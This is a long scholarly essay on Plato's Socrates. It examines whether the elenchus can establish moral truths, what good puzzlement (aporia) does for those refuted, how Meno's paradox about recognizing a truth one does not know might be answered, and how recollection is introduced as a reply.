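Kraut's main objection was that Socrates never needed anything like C. Every argument has some undefended premises, because defending every premise would take an endless series of further arguments. If undefended premises made proof impossible, nobody could prove anything. Many of Socrates' premises are simply compelling, such as that doing well and doing badly are opposites. Such beliefs need a defence only when someone finds a good reason to doubt them.

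This seems right about proof in general. But it does not rescue the argument against Polus, because Vlastos and Callicles did find good reasons to doubt its premises.

Polansky suggested more specifically that the premises could be what Aristotle called *endoxa*, reputable opinions that most people or the wise accept. Xenophon reports that Socrates argued from the most generally accepted opinions, and Socrates remarks to Polus that most people think doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it (Plato, *Gorgias* 475d). Vlastos had objected that nearly everyone disagrees with Socrates about injustice. Polansky answered that they disagree with his conclusion, not his premises, and that ordinary premises can have surprising consequences.

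This explains well why people rarely take a premise back, but it is less convincing as a reason to think the premises true. Socrates admits that almost everyone would side with Polus about whether wrongdoers can be happy (472a), and he says he dismisses the many (474a). If common opinion is evidence for step 4, it is also evidence against the conclusion. Polansky would need to explain why people are more reliable about what is shameful than about what is harmful.

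Santana argued in 2009 that the premises have better support than the thesis because Socrates and the respondent both accept the premises, whereas only the respondent accepts the thesis. Similarly, if two people see a distant figure and both think it is Jones, each has more reason to believe that it is. But agreement adds the most support when the two people have judged independently. Socrates chooses the premises and words the questions, so the respondent's "yes" adds less support than an independent observer's agreement would.

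Michael Forster argued in 2006 that some refutations need no separate premises. In these cases, the statements a respondent grants are part of what the respondent meant by his thesis, so the thesis contradicts itself. This would solve the problem wherever it applied, but it is hard to apply to Polus, because his belief about how much pain wrongdoers feel is not part of what he means when he says that suffering injustice is worse.

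### Beliefs that survive repeated testing

In 1991 Brickhouse and Smith suggested that Socrates relied on his whole history of conversations rather than any single one. Questioning shows people that they hold some moral beliefs more deeply than others, and they give up the shallower ones. This would make people worse if their deepest beliefs were wrong. But Socrates has found that those who disagree with him always yield in the end, and he infers that people's deepest moral beliefs are much the same, and right. Mark McPherran applied the idea to the premises of Socrates' arguments, arguing that Socrates uses those that nobody has overturned in earlier conversations. *Socratic Philosophizing* points out that even Benson accepts that repeated examinations can count against a view.

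This account fits the "iron and adamant" passage, where Socrates appeals to everyone he has ever met. It also gives him real evidence, since a claim that survives many tests is more likely to be true. But the evidence is only as good as the tests. Polus lost to an argument he could have answered, Charmides did not notice a change of wording, and Callicles stopped answering seriously, so some of Socrates' record reflects his skill at arguing. Most of the people he questioned were also Greek men with a similar upbringing, few of whom would have objected to slavery, so what they all believed deep down may have been only what Greeks of their time believed.

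### From consistency to truth

According to Irwin's *The Strangeness of Socrates*, a review of a later book by Vlastos, anyone who thinks the elenchus can reach moral truth must assume that the people Socrates questions start from fairly reasonable beliefs and answer honestly. They must also assume that when his questions change someone's mind, the new views are more reasonable than the old ones. This is much weaker than A, since it allows that some false beliefs may never come to light.

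The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to accept an assumption of this kind. In *Plato's Philosopher*, he admitted that consistency alone offers little comfort. But he thought that Plato tried several more ambitious methods, lost faith in them, and returned to something like the elenchus as a way to reach truth through consistency.

Davidson's view that most of anyone's beliefs are true would justify this return. He defended this view with a theory about how people understand each other. Someone learning an unknown language from scratch has to match what the speakers say with what is happening around them, and can do this only by assuming they are mostly right. If a speaker seemed wrong about almost everything to do with rivers, there would be no reason to think he was talking about rivers.

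A simple case shows how this could help Socrates. Suppose that a false belief, p, conflicts with three separate pairs of true beliefs: q and r, s and t, and u and v. Someone who keeps p must give up at least three true beliefs, one from each pair, while someone who gives up p can keep all six. So if most beliefs are true, and each false one conflicts with many of them, a person can usually become consistent with the fewest changes by dropping the false ones. A single elenchus involving only p, q and r lacks this advantage. If exactly one of the three is false and the respondent drops one at random, he will drop a true one two times out of three.

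Davidson's argument is less persuasive about ethics than about physical objects such as rivers. People can understand each other well and still be badly wrong about slavery. False moral beliefs can also support one another. An Athenian might believe that some people are natural slaves, that they cannot govern themselves and that they are better off with masters. Giving up one of these beliefs might force him to revise more of his views than keeping all three. Long questioning may still improve a person's moral beliefs overall, but Davidson's argument cannot show that any particular one is true.

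### Joint inquiry in the *Euthyphro* and *Hippias Major*

In *Recollection and "The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus"*, Gentzler points out that after Euthyphro and the sophist Hippias have run out of answers, Socrates proposes his own and examines them. If he wanted only to expose their ignorance, he could have stopped when they ran out.

Socrates suggests to Euthyphro that piety is part of justice (11e–12d), and they try to work out which part. It seems to be the part that concerns proper relations between humans and gods. But pious people do not improve the gods the way farmers improve their livestock (13a–d), and they do not seem to trade with the gods either (14e–15a). Socrates wants to continue, but Euthyphro hurries away.

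In the *Hippias Major* the question is what makes things fine. Socrates makes several proposals, and he and Hippias amend them together:

| Proposal | Reason for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The fine is what is seemly (293e) | Gold makes a thing finer only where gold is seemly | Seemly things always look fine, but some fine things do not |
| The fine is what is useful (295c) | People call eyes fine if they can see | Some things are useful for bad ends |
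| The fine is what is useful for good ends (296c–d) | This excludes things that are useful for bad ends | The fine would produce the good as a father produces a son, which seems to imply that the fine itself is not good |
| The fine is what gives pleasure through sight or hearing (297e) | This avoids the puzzle about producing the good | Nothing explains why the pleasures of food, drink and sex should not count |

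Gentzler argues that each proposal is meant to keep what was right about the previous one and remove what was wrong. Socrates and Hippias want an account that explains their judgements about particular fine things and fits their more general views, much as philosophers who seek reflective equilibrium adjust judgements and principles until they fit together. It does not matter who thought of the proposal. In the *Charmides*, Socrates says he examines Critias for the same reason he would examine himself (166c–d). This is good evidence against Vlastos's view that Socrates gave up the elenchus when he began to criticize his own proposals.

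All four proposals about the fine fail, so the inquiry produces no definition. Gentzler still sees great progress, because Socrates and Hippias have learned what a better answer would have to explain, including how something can both produce good things and be good itself. The *Euthyphro* goes a little further, because Socrates and Euthyphro find nothing wrong with the idea that piety is part of justice, only with their attempts to say which part.

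Wolfsdorf noted in 2003 that in the dialogues that seek definitions, Socrates introduces conditions that a correct answer must satisfy, and that later answers satisfy conditions that earlier ones did not. These conditions include positive moral claims, such as that temperance is always fine, but Socrates and Charmides assume this claim rather than discover it.

### What kind of positive result survives

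Santana found three refutations outside the *Gorgias* in which Socrates treats a thesis as false and expects the respondent to give it up. The most convincing is in the *Crito*. Crito wants Socrates to escape from prison, partly because most people will blame his friends if he does not. Socrates asks whether an athlete should heed everyone's praise and blame, or only his doctor's or trainer's. Crito says the athlete should heed only the expert's, since listening to the crowd would ruin his body. Socrates concludes that in questions of justice, too, they should listen to someone who understands justice and not to the majority (47a–48a).

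The comparison with training supports a more modest conclusion even if, as Crito could object, there may be no experts on justice. If most people can be mistaken about training, they can also be mistaken about justice, so a moral opinion's popularity is not enough reason to follow it. This is a positive moral truth, and it bears directly on what Socrates should do. The premises are more credible than the view this conclusion replaces, and every word keeps the same meaning throughout the argument.

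An elenchus can therefore give people good reason to accept a moral claim without proving it beyond challenge. They need to find the premises more credible than the thesis being tested, and they may have to reconsider if someone gives them a reason to doubt a premise. The argument against Polus falls short of even this standard, though its conclusion may still be true. Socrates asks Crito to accept his conclusion only on these terms. After arguing that he must stay in prison and die, he tells Crito that any objection will probably be useless, but invites him to make one if he can (54d).

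## What good does being left puzzled do?

Unlike Crito, most of the people Socrates questions reach no conclusion. Meno tells him how that feels. He had heard before they met that Socrates was always in doubt and made others doubt too, and now he feels bewitched. He compares Socrates to the torpedo fish, an electric ray that numbs whatever touches it, and says his own soul and tongue are numb. He has made countless speeches about virtue, and thought them very good, but now he cannot say what virtue is (80a–b).

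Meno complains of a loss. Socrates replies that he is more puzzled than anyone, so he resembles the fish only if it is numb itself (80c–d). This answers the charge of trickery, but it does not show that the numbness does any good. A little later, Socrates argues that it does, with the help of Meno's slave.

### Three benefits in the geometry lesson

By 84a the slave has given two wrong answers about how to double a square and has admitted that he does not know. Socrates pauses to ask Meno whether the torpedo's shock has done the slave any harm. Meno thinks not, and Socrates claims three benefits for it:

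- **Knowing one's ignorance:** the slave used to think he knew the answer, and now he knows that he does not.
- **Wanting to inquire:** he will now be glad to search for the answer, which he would never have done while he thought he had it.
- **Losing a harmful error:** he would otherwise have told many people, many times, that a square of twice the size needs sides of twice the length.

Socrates is teasing Meno with the remark about telling many people, which echoes Meno's boast about his speeches, but Meno does not seem to notice.

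A person can gain some of these benefits without others. When the slave's first answer failed, he immediately gave another wrong one, so he had lost an error but still thought he knew. A person can also recognize their ignorance without wanting to learn, as most people do with reading Hittite.

The lesson supports some of the three claims better than others. The slave says that he does not know, and he drops each wrong answer when he sees the area it gives. But only Socrates says that the slave wants to go on. Nobody asks the slave, and he could hardly walk away from a conversation his master ordered him to join. He also has little to lose by being shown wrong, whereas people who think they understand virtue often have a reputation and a way of life at stake.

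### The purge of false conceit

In Plato's *Sophist*, a visitor from Elea makes a more general case. He says that fathers usually correct their sons by scolding or advising them, but that some people have given up on this because nobody who thinks himself wise will try to learn what he believes he already knows. They instead question such a person, compare his opinions, and show that these contradict one another about the same things and in the same respects. People who see their own contradictions become "angry with themselves and gentle towards others", and lose their inflated opinions of themselves (230b–c, trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921).

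The visitor compares the questioners to doctors who believe that food cannot help a body until they have removed whatever is blocking it. The questioners likewise believe that a soul cannot benefit from teaching until the opinions blocking it are removed (230c–d). He hesitates to call them sophists, because the resemblance may be as misleading as that of a wolf to a dog (231a). He does not name Socrates, but the procedure is recognizably the elenchus.

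On this defence, the purge removes a person's belief that he is wise. As Benson argued, a contradiction is enough to discredit that belief, so the refutation need not show which of his beliefs about virtue is false. But the medical comparison also limits the claim, because a patient who is purged and never fed will starve. By the same comparison, refutation prepares a person to learn but is not enough without the learning.

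Richard Robinson, who wrote an influential study of Plato's early method, thought that Socrates mainly wanted to deliver this shock. Gentzler reports that Robinson takes Socrates to be speaking ironically when he says that he and his respondent are inquiring together. According to Robinson, Plato expected the shame and humility of being refuted to improve a person's character. One objection is that practice in argument makes people cleverer but not morally better. Plato's answer depends on the view that virtue is a kind of knowledge. If it is, people who wrongly think they have this knowledge cannot become good until they discover that they lack it. Removing that false belief does much less to make them good if virtue also depends on habits and feelings, as Aristotle later argued.

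Fiore (2020), in *Honesty, Shame, Courage*, agrees that shame is part of the process but adds that respondents need courage to keep going. Her evidence includes the general Nicias, who warns in the *Laches* that anyone who talks with Socrates will end up giving an account of his own life (187e–188a), but does not mind this himself. After Socrates refutes his definition of courage, Nicias says that he will work on it later with other people (200b). His example shows that someone can still be willing to continue after a refutation, although Nicias was already willing before it began.

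### The midwife

Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. Fowler, 1921) gives a different picture of puzzlement. The young mathematician Theaetetus has often tried to say what knowledge is, and he has never satisfied himself but cannot stop caring about the question. Socrates tells him that these are labour pains (148e). Socrates says he is a midwife like his mother, but for men's souls. Greek midwives were women past childbearing, and he too is barren, because he has no wisdom of his own. His greatest skill is testing whether a young man's idea is genuine or a phantom (150b–c). People who make progress with him, he says, have learned nothing from him but have found many fine things in themselves (150d).

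The *Theaetetus* is weak evidence that refutation makes people want to inquire, because Theaetetus already wanted to. He was in pain before he had put his ideas into words, whereas Meno went numb after his had failed. Socrates also admits that he cannot help everyone. He sends young men who he thinks have nothing to deliver to other teachers, such as the sophist Prodicus (151b), and he says that many people have been ready to bite him for taking some foolish notion away from them (151c).

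Socrates explains other failures by saying that the young men left too soon. One of them, Aristides, kept bad company after leaving and lost what he had gained (150e–151a). This may be true, but if those who improve owe it to Socrates and the god, and those who do not improve left early, no outcome could count against his method.

By the end of the *Theaetetus*, all of Theaetetus' definitions have failed. Socrates tells him that any later ideas he has will be better because of this examination. If he has none, he will still be gentler company, because he will not think he knows what he does not (210b–c). This is Plato's plainest claim that aporia improves a person even if nothing replaces the views he has lost. But Theaetetus is a poor test of this claim. Arieti points out in a chapter on the dialogue that Theaetetus is modest from the start, unlike Euthyphro and Meno, who stay confident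 however often they turn out to be wrong.

### Three respondents who were not improved

Euthyphro is prosecuting his father over the death of a hired labourer. The labourer had killed a slave, and the father tied him up and left him in a ditch, where he died. Euthyphro's relatives think the prosecution is impious, but he is sure he knows better (4b–e). By the end he has failed to say what piety is, and Socrates says that Euthyphro would surely not risk prosecuting an old man without knowing what it is. Euthyphro replies that he is in a hurry (15d–e). He does not admit ignorance or want to inquire, and Plato does not say whether he dropped the case. The biographer Diogenes Laertius, writing some six centuries later, says Socrates talked him out of it.

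Meno does better, but not for long. Benson counts him among the few who accept their ignorance, but Ebrey, in *The Meno*, thinks that Meno blames Socrates for numbing him. Either way, after agreeing that people should search for what they do not know, Meno asks to return to his first question, whether virtue is teachable (86c–d). Ebrey also notes that each of Meno's definitions leaves room for injustice. Meno agrees that this is a problem each time Socrates points it out, then makes the same mistake in a new form. Giving up these definitions never leads him to give up the mistaken belief behind them, that living well means having power over others.

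Callicles is the hardest case because he is not even puzzled. Late in Plato's *Gorgias* he says that Socrates seems to speak well but that, like most people, he is not quite persuaded (513c). He has no reply to the argument but keeps his view, much like people in experiments on "moral dumbfounding", who stick to a moral verdict after running out of reasons for it. Arieti, in *Interpreting Plato*, asks what good Socrates' victory does if it makes his fellow citizens worse and teaches them to despise philosophy.

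### Clitophon's complaint

These three could all be called bad students, but Clitophon is a willing student. He is an Athenian politician who has spent a long time with Socrates. Plato's short dialogue *Clitophon*, which R. G. Bury translated in 1929, consists almost entirely of his speech explaining why he is thinking of leaving.

Clitophon admires Socrates for telling people that they chase money and neglect their souls. He is convinced and wants to know what to do next. If someone urged him to look after his body, he could ask how and be told gymnastics and medicine. When he asks the same about the soul, Socrates' companions say justice. But medicine produces health as well as new doctors, and carpentry produces houses as well as new carpenters, so Clitophon asks what justice produces besides new just people (409a–b).

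The companions suggest that justice produces "the beneficial", "the right", "the useful" or "the profitable", but these words could describe what any craft produces. The cleverest of them says that justice produces friendship in cities. He argues that friendship is always good and that real friendship is agreement. It cannot be agreement in opinion, which is often harmful, so it must be shared knowledge. The bystanders object that medicine is shared knowledge too, and that doctors can say what their knowledge is about (409d–410a). Socrates' own answer fails too, because he tells Clitophon that justice helps friends and harms enemies, but later it turns out that a just man harms nobody.

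Clitophon concludes that Socrates either does not know what justice is or will not tell him. He says Socrates is worth everything to people whom nobody has yet urged to care about virtue, but almost a hindrance to those who already care (410e). The dialogue ends without a reply from Socrates.

The Victorian historian George Grote, in *Plato, and the Other Companions of Sokrates*, thought the complaint unanswerable. Socrates says much the same about himself in the *Apology*, Plato's version of his defence speech, where he compares himself to a gadfly that stings a sluggish horse awake and denies that he teaches anyone anything. Grote thought the questioning roused people without giving them direction. In a phrase Gentzler quotes, he called it "the negative arm of philosophy", which can test and refute beliefs but cannot supply justified ones. He suspected that Plato left the *Clitophon* unfinished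 because any positive answer, including the account of justice in the *Republic*, would have failed under the same cross-examination.

Some scholars, including Friedrich Schleiermacher, have denied that Plato wrote the *Clitophon*. Grote thought he did, but the complaint has the same force whoever wrote it. Moore (2014) objects to reading the ending as a defeat, because Socrates may have had a response that Plato does not show, and readers have to ask what he might do next. Moore is right, but this does not help Clitophon. He already has the desire to inquire that Socrates promised in the *Meno*, and it is about to take him to Thrasymachus, who has answers and thinks justice is the advantage of the stronger.

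### What young people can lose

In Book VII of Plato's *Republic* (537e–539d), Socrates describes a worse outcome. He imagines a boy who grows up in a rich family, surrounded by flatterers, and learns as a young man that his supposed parents are not his own. He used to respect them more than the flatterers, but now he respects them less, and unless he is unusually decent or finds his real parents, he will start to live as the flatterers suggest.

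The supposed parents stand for what people learn in childhood about what is just and honourable. When someone asks a young man what "honourable" means, he repeats what he was taught and is refuted again and again, until he thinks that nothing is any more honourable than shameful. He no longer respects his old convictions and has not found true ones, so he turns to whatever way of life flatters his desires. Plato adds that young people who get a taste for argument also begin refuting others for fun, "like puppy-dogs" that enjoy tearing at anyone near them. In his ideal city, students therefore begin this kind of argument only at thirty, and only if they have steady characters.

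Refutation can be dangerous because the respondent may give up a true belief and keep the false one. Early in the *Republic*, an old man seems to think that justice means telling the truth and paying back what one owes. Socrates asks whether one should return weapons to a friend who has gone mad (331c). A sensible listener concludes that the definition is wrong, but a careless one may conclude that debts do not matter. He would then have lost a true opinion about debts because he could not explain it, and would have been better off without the refutation.

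### Who benefits, and who is at fault?

One reply to these cases is that Plato wrote for readers, who may benefit even if Euthyphro does not. They can stop at any step, see what Charmides missed, and admit a mistake without an audience. This defends Plato's books well but does little to justify Socrates' conversations. The visitor in the *Sophist* says that listeners get the most pleasure from a refutation, while the person refuted gets the most lasting benefit (230c). Readers resemble the listeners, and those who only watch Euthyphro fail may come away thinking better of themselves, which is the conceit the purge was meant to cure. Readers have to answer Socrates' questions themselves to gain what he offers.

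The other reply is that the respondent is at fault. Socrates tells Callicles that the love of the people in his soul is resisting the argument, and that he would be persuaded if they examined the same questions often and better (513c–d). Ebrey explains Meno's case similarly. Socrates thinks people pursue what they really believe to be good, so Meno cannot change his mind about virtue without changing how he lives, and one conversation is too short for that. This is a convincing account of why arguments about ethics so often fail. But it implies that aporia is not enough, and it is hard to reconcile with the promise that aporia cures conceit, because the cure would work on Theaetetus and Nicias, who need it least, but not on Euthyphro and Meno.

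### Progress without a replacement view

Aporia can be moral progress even when nothing replaces the lost view. A doctor who discovers that her usual treatment has no basis and stops giving it has improved, even if she knows of no better one. Euthyphro would have improved in the same way if he had become less sure of himself and put off prosecuting his father. Knowing one's ignorance is most valuable in such cases, when someone is about to harm others by relying on expertise he does not have.

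The desire to inquire is less valuable if it leads nowhere, and Clitophon shows that it may lead to a worse teacher. Losing a belief is progress only if the belief was false or harmful, and the elenchus cannot guarantee that it was.

Puzzlement is safest when it unsettles people's definitions and their confidence in their own wisdom but leaves their decent convictions in place. Socrates is the best example. At his trial he denies that he is wise and says he does not know what happens after death, but he immediately adds that he does know it is bad and shameful to do wrong (*Apology* 29b).

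## How would you recognize a moral truth you did not already know?

Socrates answers Meno's complaint about numbness by suggesting that they look for virtue together. This is a new kind of offer. Ebrey, in *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014), points out that until now one of them has always claimed to have an answer for the other to examine. Now neither does, and Meno asks three questions about how they could find one (80d):

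- How will Socrates look for virtue when he does not know at all what it is?
- Among all the things he does not know, which will he propose as the one he is looking for?
- Even if he hits on the right one, how will he know that it is the thing he did not know?

The last of these is the recognition question. Socrates says he sees what Meno means, and restates the problem as a dilemma (80e). With its unspoken first step added, it runs:

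1. A person either knows a thing or does not know it.
2. If he knows it, he cannot search for it, because he has no need to.
3. If he does not know it, he cannot search for it, because he does not know what to search for.
4. So nobody can search for anything.

Socrates calls this argument "eristic" ("captious" in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation of Plato), meaning the kind people use to win or to block a discussion. Ebrey thinks the label describes Meno's motive, which is to avoid the search, and does not imply that the argument is trivial.

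### What Socrates leaves out

The dilemma is broader than Meno's questions because it applies to anyone searching for anything, including people who already know what they are searching for. But it leaves out recognition. Socrates' reason in step 3 is about how a search starts, and he says nothing about how it ends.

The poet and philosopher Xenophanes raised the problem of recognition about a century before the *Meno*, when he wrote that even someone who happened to say the complete truth would not know it.

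Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, thinks the omission is harmless because whatever explains how people can start a search also explains how they can recognize what they find. Ebrey denies that there is an omission. He argues that people search in order to find, so they would have no reason to search if they could never recognize the answer. On his reading, a person who does not know what to search for can neither propose nor recognize the right answer.

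This explains well why the recognition question troubles Meno, whom Socrates has just invited to search. But showing that ignorant people can begin a search would be enough to refute the dilemma as Socrates words it, while leaving Meno's last question unanswered.

### Keys, proofs and definitions

In everyday life the recognition question is easy to answer. People who have lost their keys can recognize them because they know what keys look like. Ebrey adds the example of someone searching for a geometric proof. She knows what she wants to prove and how geometers prove things, so she can recognize a proof if she stumbles on one.

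A definition of virtue is harder to recognize because of four demands that, in Ebrey's account, Socrates has already made:

- **Unity:** the definition must pick out one thing that all the virtues share (72c).
- **Explanation:** they must be virtues because of this thing (72c).
- **Priority over properties:** nobody can know what virtue is like, including whether people can teach it, before knowing what it is (71b).
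- **Priority over parts:** nobody can know a part of virtue, such as justice, before knowing virtue itself (79c).

A definition of piety can name one feature that all pious things share without explaining what makes them pious. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether things are pious because the gods love them (10a). Euthyphro answers that the gods love them because they are pious. So even if the gods love all pious things and nothing else, their love does not make those things pious, and "what all the gods love" does not explain what piety is.

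In *True Belief in the Meno*, Dimas argues that Meno accepts the priority over properties, the principle that one must know what a thing is before knowing what it is like, only as common sense. Someone with no idea who Meno is, for example, cannot tell whether he is rich. Socrates then applies the principle to virtue much more strictly, assuming that anyone who cannot define virtue does not know at all what it is. Meno may have good reason to feel that Socrates now requires more than he agreed to.

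These rules make it hard even to propose a definition. Meno could keep guessing forever, for example that virtue is putting on a hat or clapping one's hands. Ebrey contrasts this with the situation of a parent who is trying to calm a crying baby and cannot be sure what will work but knows what usually does.

Recognition is even harder. Suppose someone sends you into a room to fetch his nephew's favourite toy. You could pick it up without recognizing it. If he adds that it is the shiniest object in the room, you will know it at once. Nobody can give you such a clue about virtue, because the clue would be a fact about what virtue is like or about its parts, and you would need to know the definition of virtue to know that fact. You would therefore already need to know the definition in order to recognize it.

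This still leaves room for some relevant knowledge. As Fine points out, people can know what oats and water are before they know what porridge is. Perhaps they can likewise know the things that a correct definition of virtue would mention. That would help them propose a definition but not recognize a correct one, since someone who knows what oats and water are may still not recognize porridge.

### Is the priority of definition a fallacy?

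The British philosopher Peter Geach thought that Socrates had created this difficulty for himself. In 1966 he accused Socrates of a "Socratic fallacy", the belief that people cannot know they are applying a word correctly unless they can give a general criterion for it, and that examples are no use in finding that criterion.

Geach replied that "we know heaps of things" without being able to define our terms. Most people can tell a game from a job, though few could define either. People who want a definition usually begin with examples. If they agree about which actions are brave, they can look for a criterion that fits those actions, and if they agree on a criterion, they can use it to judge examples. But if they agree on neither, Geach said, they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by the word, and any benefit from the discussion is accidental. His complaint is close to Meno's,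 because they would then have nothing to check a proposed definition against.

Scholars disagree about whether Socrates held these beliefs. He certainly uses examples. In the *Laches* he lists several kinds of brave people and asks what they have in common (191e). Brickhouse and Smith concluded that he requires only experts to have a definition, because they have to judge brave actions in general, and that ordinary people can know some clear cases without one.

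Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, rejects this solution because of a passage in the *Hippias Major*. Socrates describes a rude acquaintance, evidently himself in disguise, who asks how he can know whether anyone has spoken finely, or done anything else finely, when he does not know what the fine is (304d–e). The question covers every case, including the easy ones. Wolfsdorf therefore attributes two principles to Socrates. For courage they would be:

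- If you do not know what courage is, you cannot know whether any person or action is brave.
- If you do not know what courage is, you cannot know any substantive ethical fact about it, such as whether it is good.

The word "substantive" matters, because otherwise Socrates could not even know that he and Laches were talking about courage.

A better defence is to accept that Socrates held the principles and ask what he meant by "know". *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998) argues that the supposed fallacy is an innocent consequence of Plato's theory of knowledge, on which a true opinion becomes knowledge only when someone works out why it is true. Ebrey, following Dominic Scott, applies this to examples. If an act is brave because of what courage is, someone who cannot say what courage is cannot fully explain why the act is brave. By Plato's standard he does not know that the act is brave,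 though he may have a true opinion that it is. Most of the "heaps of things" Geach had in mind would count as true opinions in this sense.

This defence answers Geach, but it means that Socrates must be using "know" in a looser sense when he tells the jury that he knows it is shameful to do wrong, since he does not claim to be able to define wrongdoing. It does let people use examples and other clues again, as long as they treat them as opinions. Whether Meno's puzzle has a solution then depends on whether opinions are enough to recognize a definition.

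### How true opinion starts a search

Fine and Terence Irwin think that Meno's puzzle rests on a mistake. In their view, Meno assumes that someone who does not know what virtue is has no opinions about it at all. Such a person would have nothing to aim at and no way to recognize what he found. But Socrates has many opinions about virtue, and lacks only the explanation that would turn them into knowledge.

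Step 3 of the dilemma is false because people can use true opinions to search for what they do not know. Scientists could investigate what water was before anyone knew it was H₂O because they had enough true opinions to pick it out. Fine defends the same view in *Inquiry in the Meno* (2022), where she calls the paradox valid but unsound, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises but one of them is false.

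This explains convincingly how a search starts, but less convincingly what worries Meno. Ebrey notes that Socrates says he does not know "at all" what virtue is, yet he plainly has thoughts about it, so the phrase cannot mean that his mind is blank. A reviewer of *The Possibility of Inquiry* adds that when Socrates later praises true opinion, Meno asks why people value knowledge so much more (97d). Meno seems already to have known that there was something between knowledge and total ignorance. If so, reminding him of it would not have removed his worry.

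### Does true opinion show that the search is over?

Fine thinks true opinion also answers the recognition question. A search is a long process in which people find conflicts among their opinions, give up the false ones and gain new true ones. They do not need to know which opinions are true, as long as they in fact rely on the true ones. By the end they will probably realize that they have the answer, though she says there are "no guarantees".

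Scott thought this was enough to answer Meno but not a deeper version of his question. Suppose Socrates and Meno describe what they are looking for as well as they can, and later find a definition that matches the description. They will know that it matches, but if the description is only an opinion, why should the match show that the definition is true? Scott said they would be trapped in a "circle of belief". He concluded that they could escape only if they already had knowledge, even if they were not aware of it.

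Ebrey objects that this relies on the very strong principle that people can get knowledge only from earlier knowledge. He also finds it distant from the text, since Meno asks about recognizing the thing found and does not mention an initial description. Both objections are fair, but the worry about the match doesn't depend on the principle. Dimas makes a similar point about refutation, arguing that true opinions help people make progress only if people can identify those opinions as true.

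Two imaginary groups show the difficulty. One begins with mostly true opinions about virtue, and the other with mostly false ones that happen to support each other. Both groups test definitions against their opinions, revise whatever conflicts, and stop when everything fits. The first group may well have found the truth, but the only reason its members can give for thinking so is that the definition fits everything they believe, and the second group can give the same reason. An observer who already knew what virtue was could tell the groups apart, but the members could not tell which group they were in.

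Someone might reply that this asks for too much, because people recognize their friends' faces without being able to prove that their memories are accurate. On this view, it is enough that they are reliable, even if they are sometimes wrong. But people have many chances to find out how reliable they are at recognizing faces, because a stranger who looks like a friend will not answer to the friend's name. Applying the same reply to virtue requires some reason to think that people's opinions about it are reliable too. Fine agrees that people's tendency to rely on true opinions needs explaining, and she thinks Plato offers recollection as the explanation.

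Ebrey also argues that true opinions cannot identify an explanation. Suppose that virtue is knowledge, and that I have a true opinion that Jeff is virtuous. This does not tell me what virtue is. Nor does it help if I also have a true opinion that Jeff has knowledge, since he might have both by coincidence. I need to believe that knowledge is what makes Jeff virtuous. But that opinion already includes the explanation, so it seems to be the knowledge I was looking for.

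The last step needs more support. If my only reason for believing that knowledge makes Jeff virtuous is that a famous teacher told me so, I have the right explanation, but I have not worked it out and cannot tell that the teacher is right. By Plato's standard, my belief is still an opinion. An explanation can also be supported by many cases, even if none is enough alone. Long before anyone knew about vitamin C, ships' doctors compared patients and found that citrus fruit cured scurvy. Those doctors could see who had recovered, but someone who compares virtuous people in the same way must first be right about who is virtuous.

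### When to stop looking for courage

The search for a definition of courage in the *Laches* shows how we might recognize success. Laches first says that a brave man stays at his post, fights the enemy and does not run away (190e). Socrates replies that cavalry can fight bravely while retreating, and that people can be brave at sea, in illness, in poverty and in resisting their own desires (191a–e). Laches next suggests that courage is endurance of the soul, but he thinks courage is always fine, and endurance can be foolish and harmful (192b–d).

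Suppose two friends later take up the search and define courage as standing by what one has good reason to think worthwhile, despite danger. How could they tell whether to stop searching?

The friends could begin by trying new cases. By their definition, a patient who goes through a painful, risky operation so that she can see her children grow up is brave, and a gambler who stakes his family's house for a thrill is not. If these results seem right to the friends, and they did not have these people in mind when they wrote the definition, that is better evidence for it than its fit with the cases they started from.

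They could then ask whether the definition explains their verdicts. A list of brave acts might fit every case without explaining why any of them is brave. Their definition explains why retreating cavalry can be brave, since the horsemen may be standing by their city even while they give up ground.

The definition should also solve the puzzles that defeated earlier attempts. Laches could not explain why the unskilled man who dives into a well seems braver than the expert, yet also foolish. The friends can say that the unskilled man faces more danger, but that his dive is brave only if he has a good enough reason for it, such as saving a drowning child. Aristotle makes the same point in general terms in a passage of the *Metaphysics* that Fine discusses (995a–b). He says that people who search without first working through the puzzles cannot tell whether they have found what they were looking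 for, whereas the goal is clear to those who have worked through them. Aporia can therefore help with recognition, because each puzzle is a test for the next answer.

If the definition passes all these tests, the friends have good reason to accept it for now. But they could still be wrong, because a mistaken definition could pass similar tests. The Greek word for courage, *andreia*, comes from the word for a man. A soldier who had only heard men praised for fighting might define courage as daring in battle. His definition would fit every example he could think of, and he could explain away Socrates' other cases by saying that people in illness or poverty are merely patient.

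Suppose he then watches his sister nurse neighbours through a plague, at great risk to herself, and finds that he admires her just as he admires his bravest comrades. His reaction is a reason to doubt his definition, and it did not come from anything he already believed about courage. It might get him out of Scott's circle. But he might also dismiss it as affection for his sister. He is right to trust it only if his admiration is sensitive to courage itself, and not only to his upbringing or his feelings about his family.

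### What a full answer needs

A full answer to Meno must therefore describe a sign of success that people can use before they know the definition. The sign must also let them tell a correct definition from a wrong one that fits their opinions equally well.

There must be some reason to trust the sign by which people recognize a moral truth, even if it is fallible. This requires an explanation of why their judgements about courage or justice tend to be right, or at least tend to improve with examination. Because Socrates wants to know why things are virtuous, people must also be able to see why a definition is correct. If a reliable oracle lit a green lamp whenever someone gave the right answer, they could tell when to stop looking, but they would still have only a true opinion.

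Finally, the answer must leave something to discover. If people could recognize virtue only because they already knew fully and consciously what it was, they would have no reason to search, which is step 2 of the dilemma. Socrates therefore needs people to have some connection with the truth about virtue without being able to state it, and he proposes that their souls learned it before they were born.

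## How is recollection supposed to answer Meno's paradox?

Socrates takes this idea from priests and poets who hold that the soul never perishes but leaves one body at death and later enters another, and that people should therefore live as piously as they can (81a–b). He quotes lines, probably by Pindar, in which Persephone, queen of the dead, accepts atonement for an ancient wrong and sends souls back to the sunlight to become kings and wise men.

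He then draws conclusions about learning (81c–d):

1. The soul has been born many times and has seen everything in this world and the underworld, so there is nothing it has not learned.
2. It can therefore recollect what it once knew about virtue and other things.
3. All nature is akin, so someone who has recollected one thing can discover all the rest, if he is brave and does not tire of searching.
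4. Seeking and learning are therefore wholly recollection (in Greek, *anamnêsis*).

Plato does not explain how all nature is akin. Presumably one truth leads to another, much as the name of a street can bring back the name of a friend who lived there.

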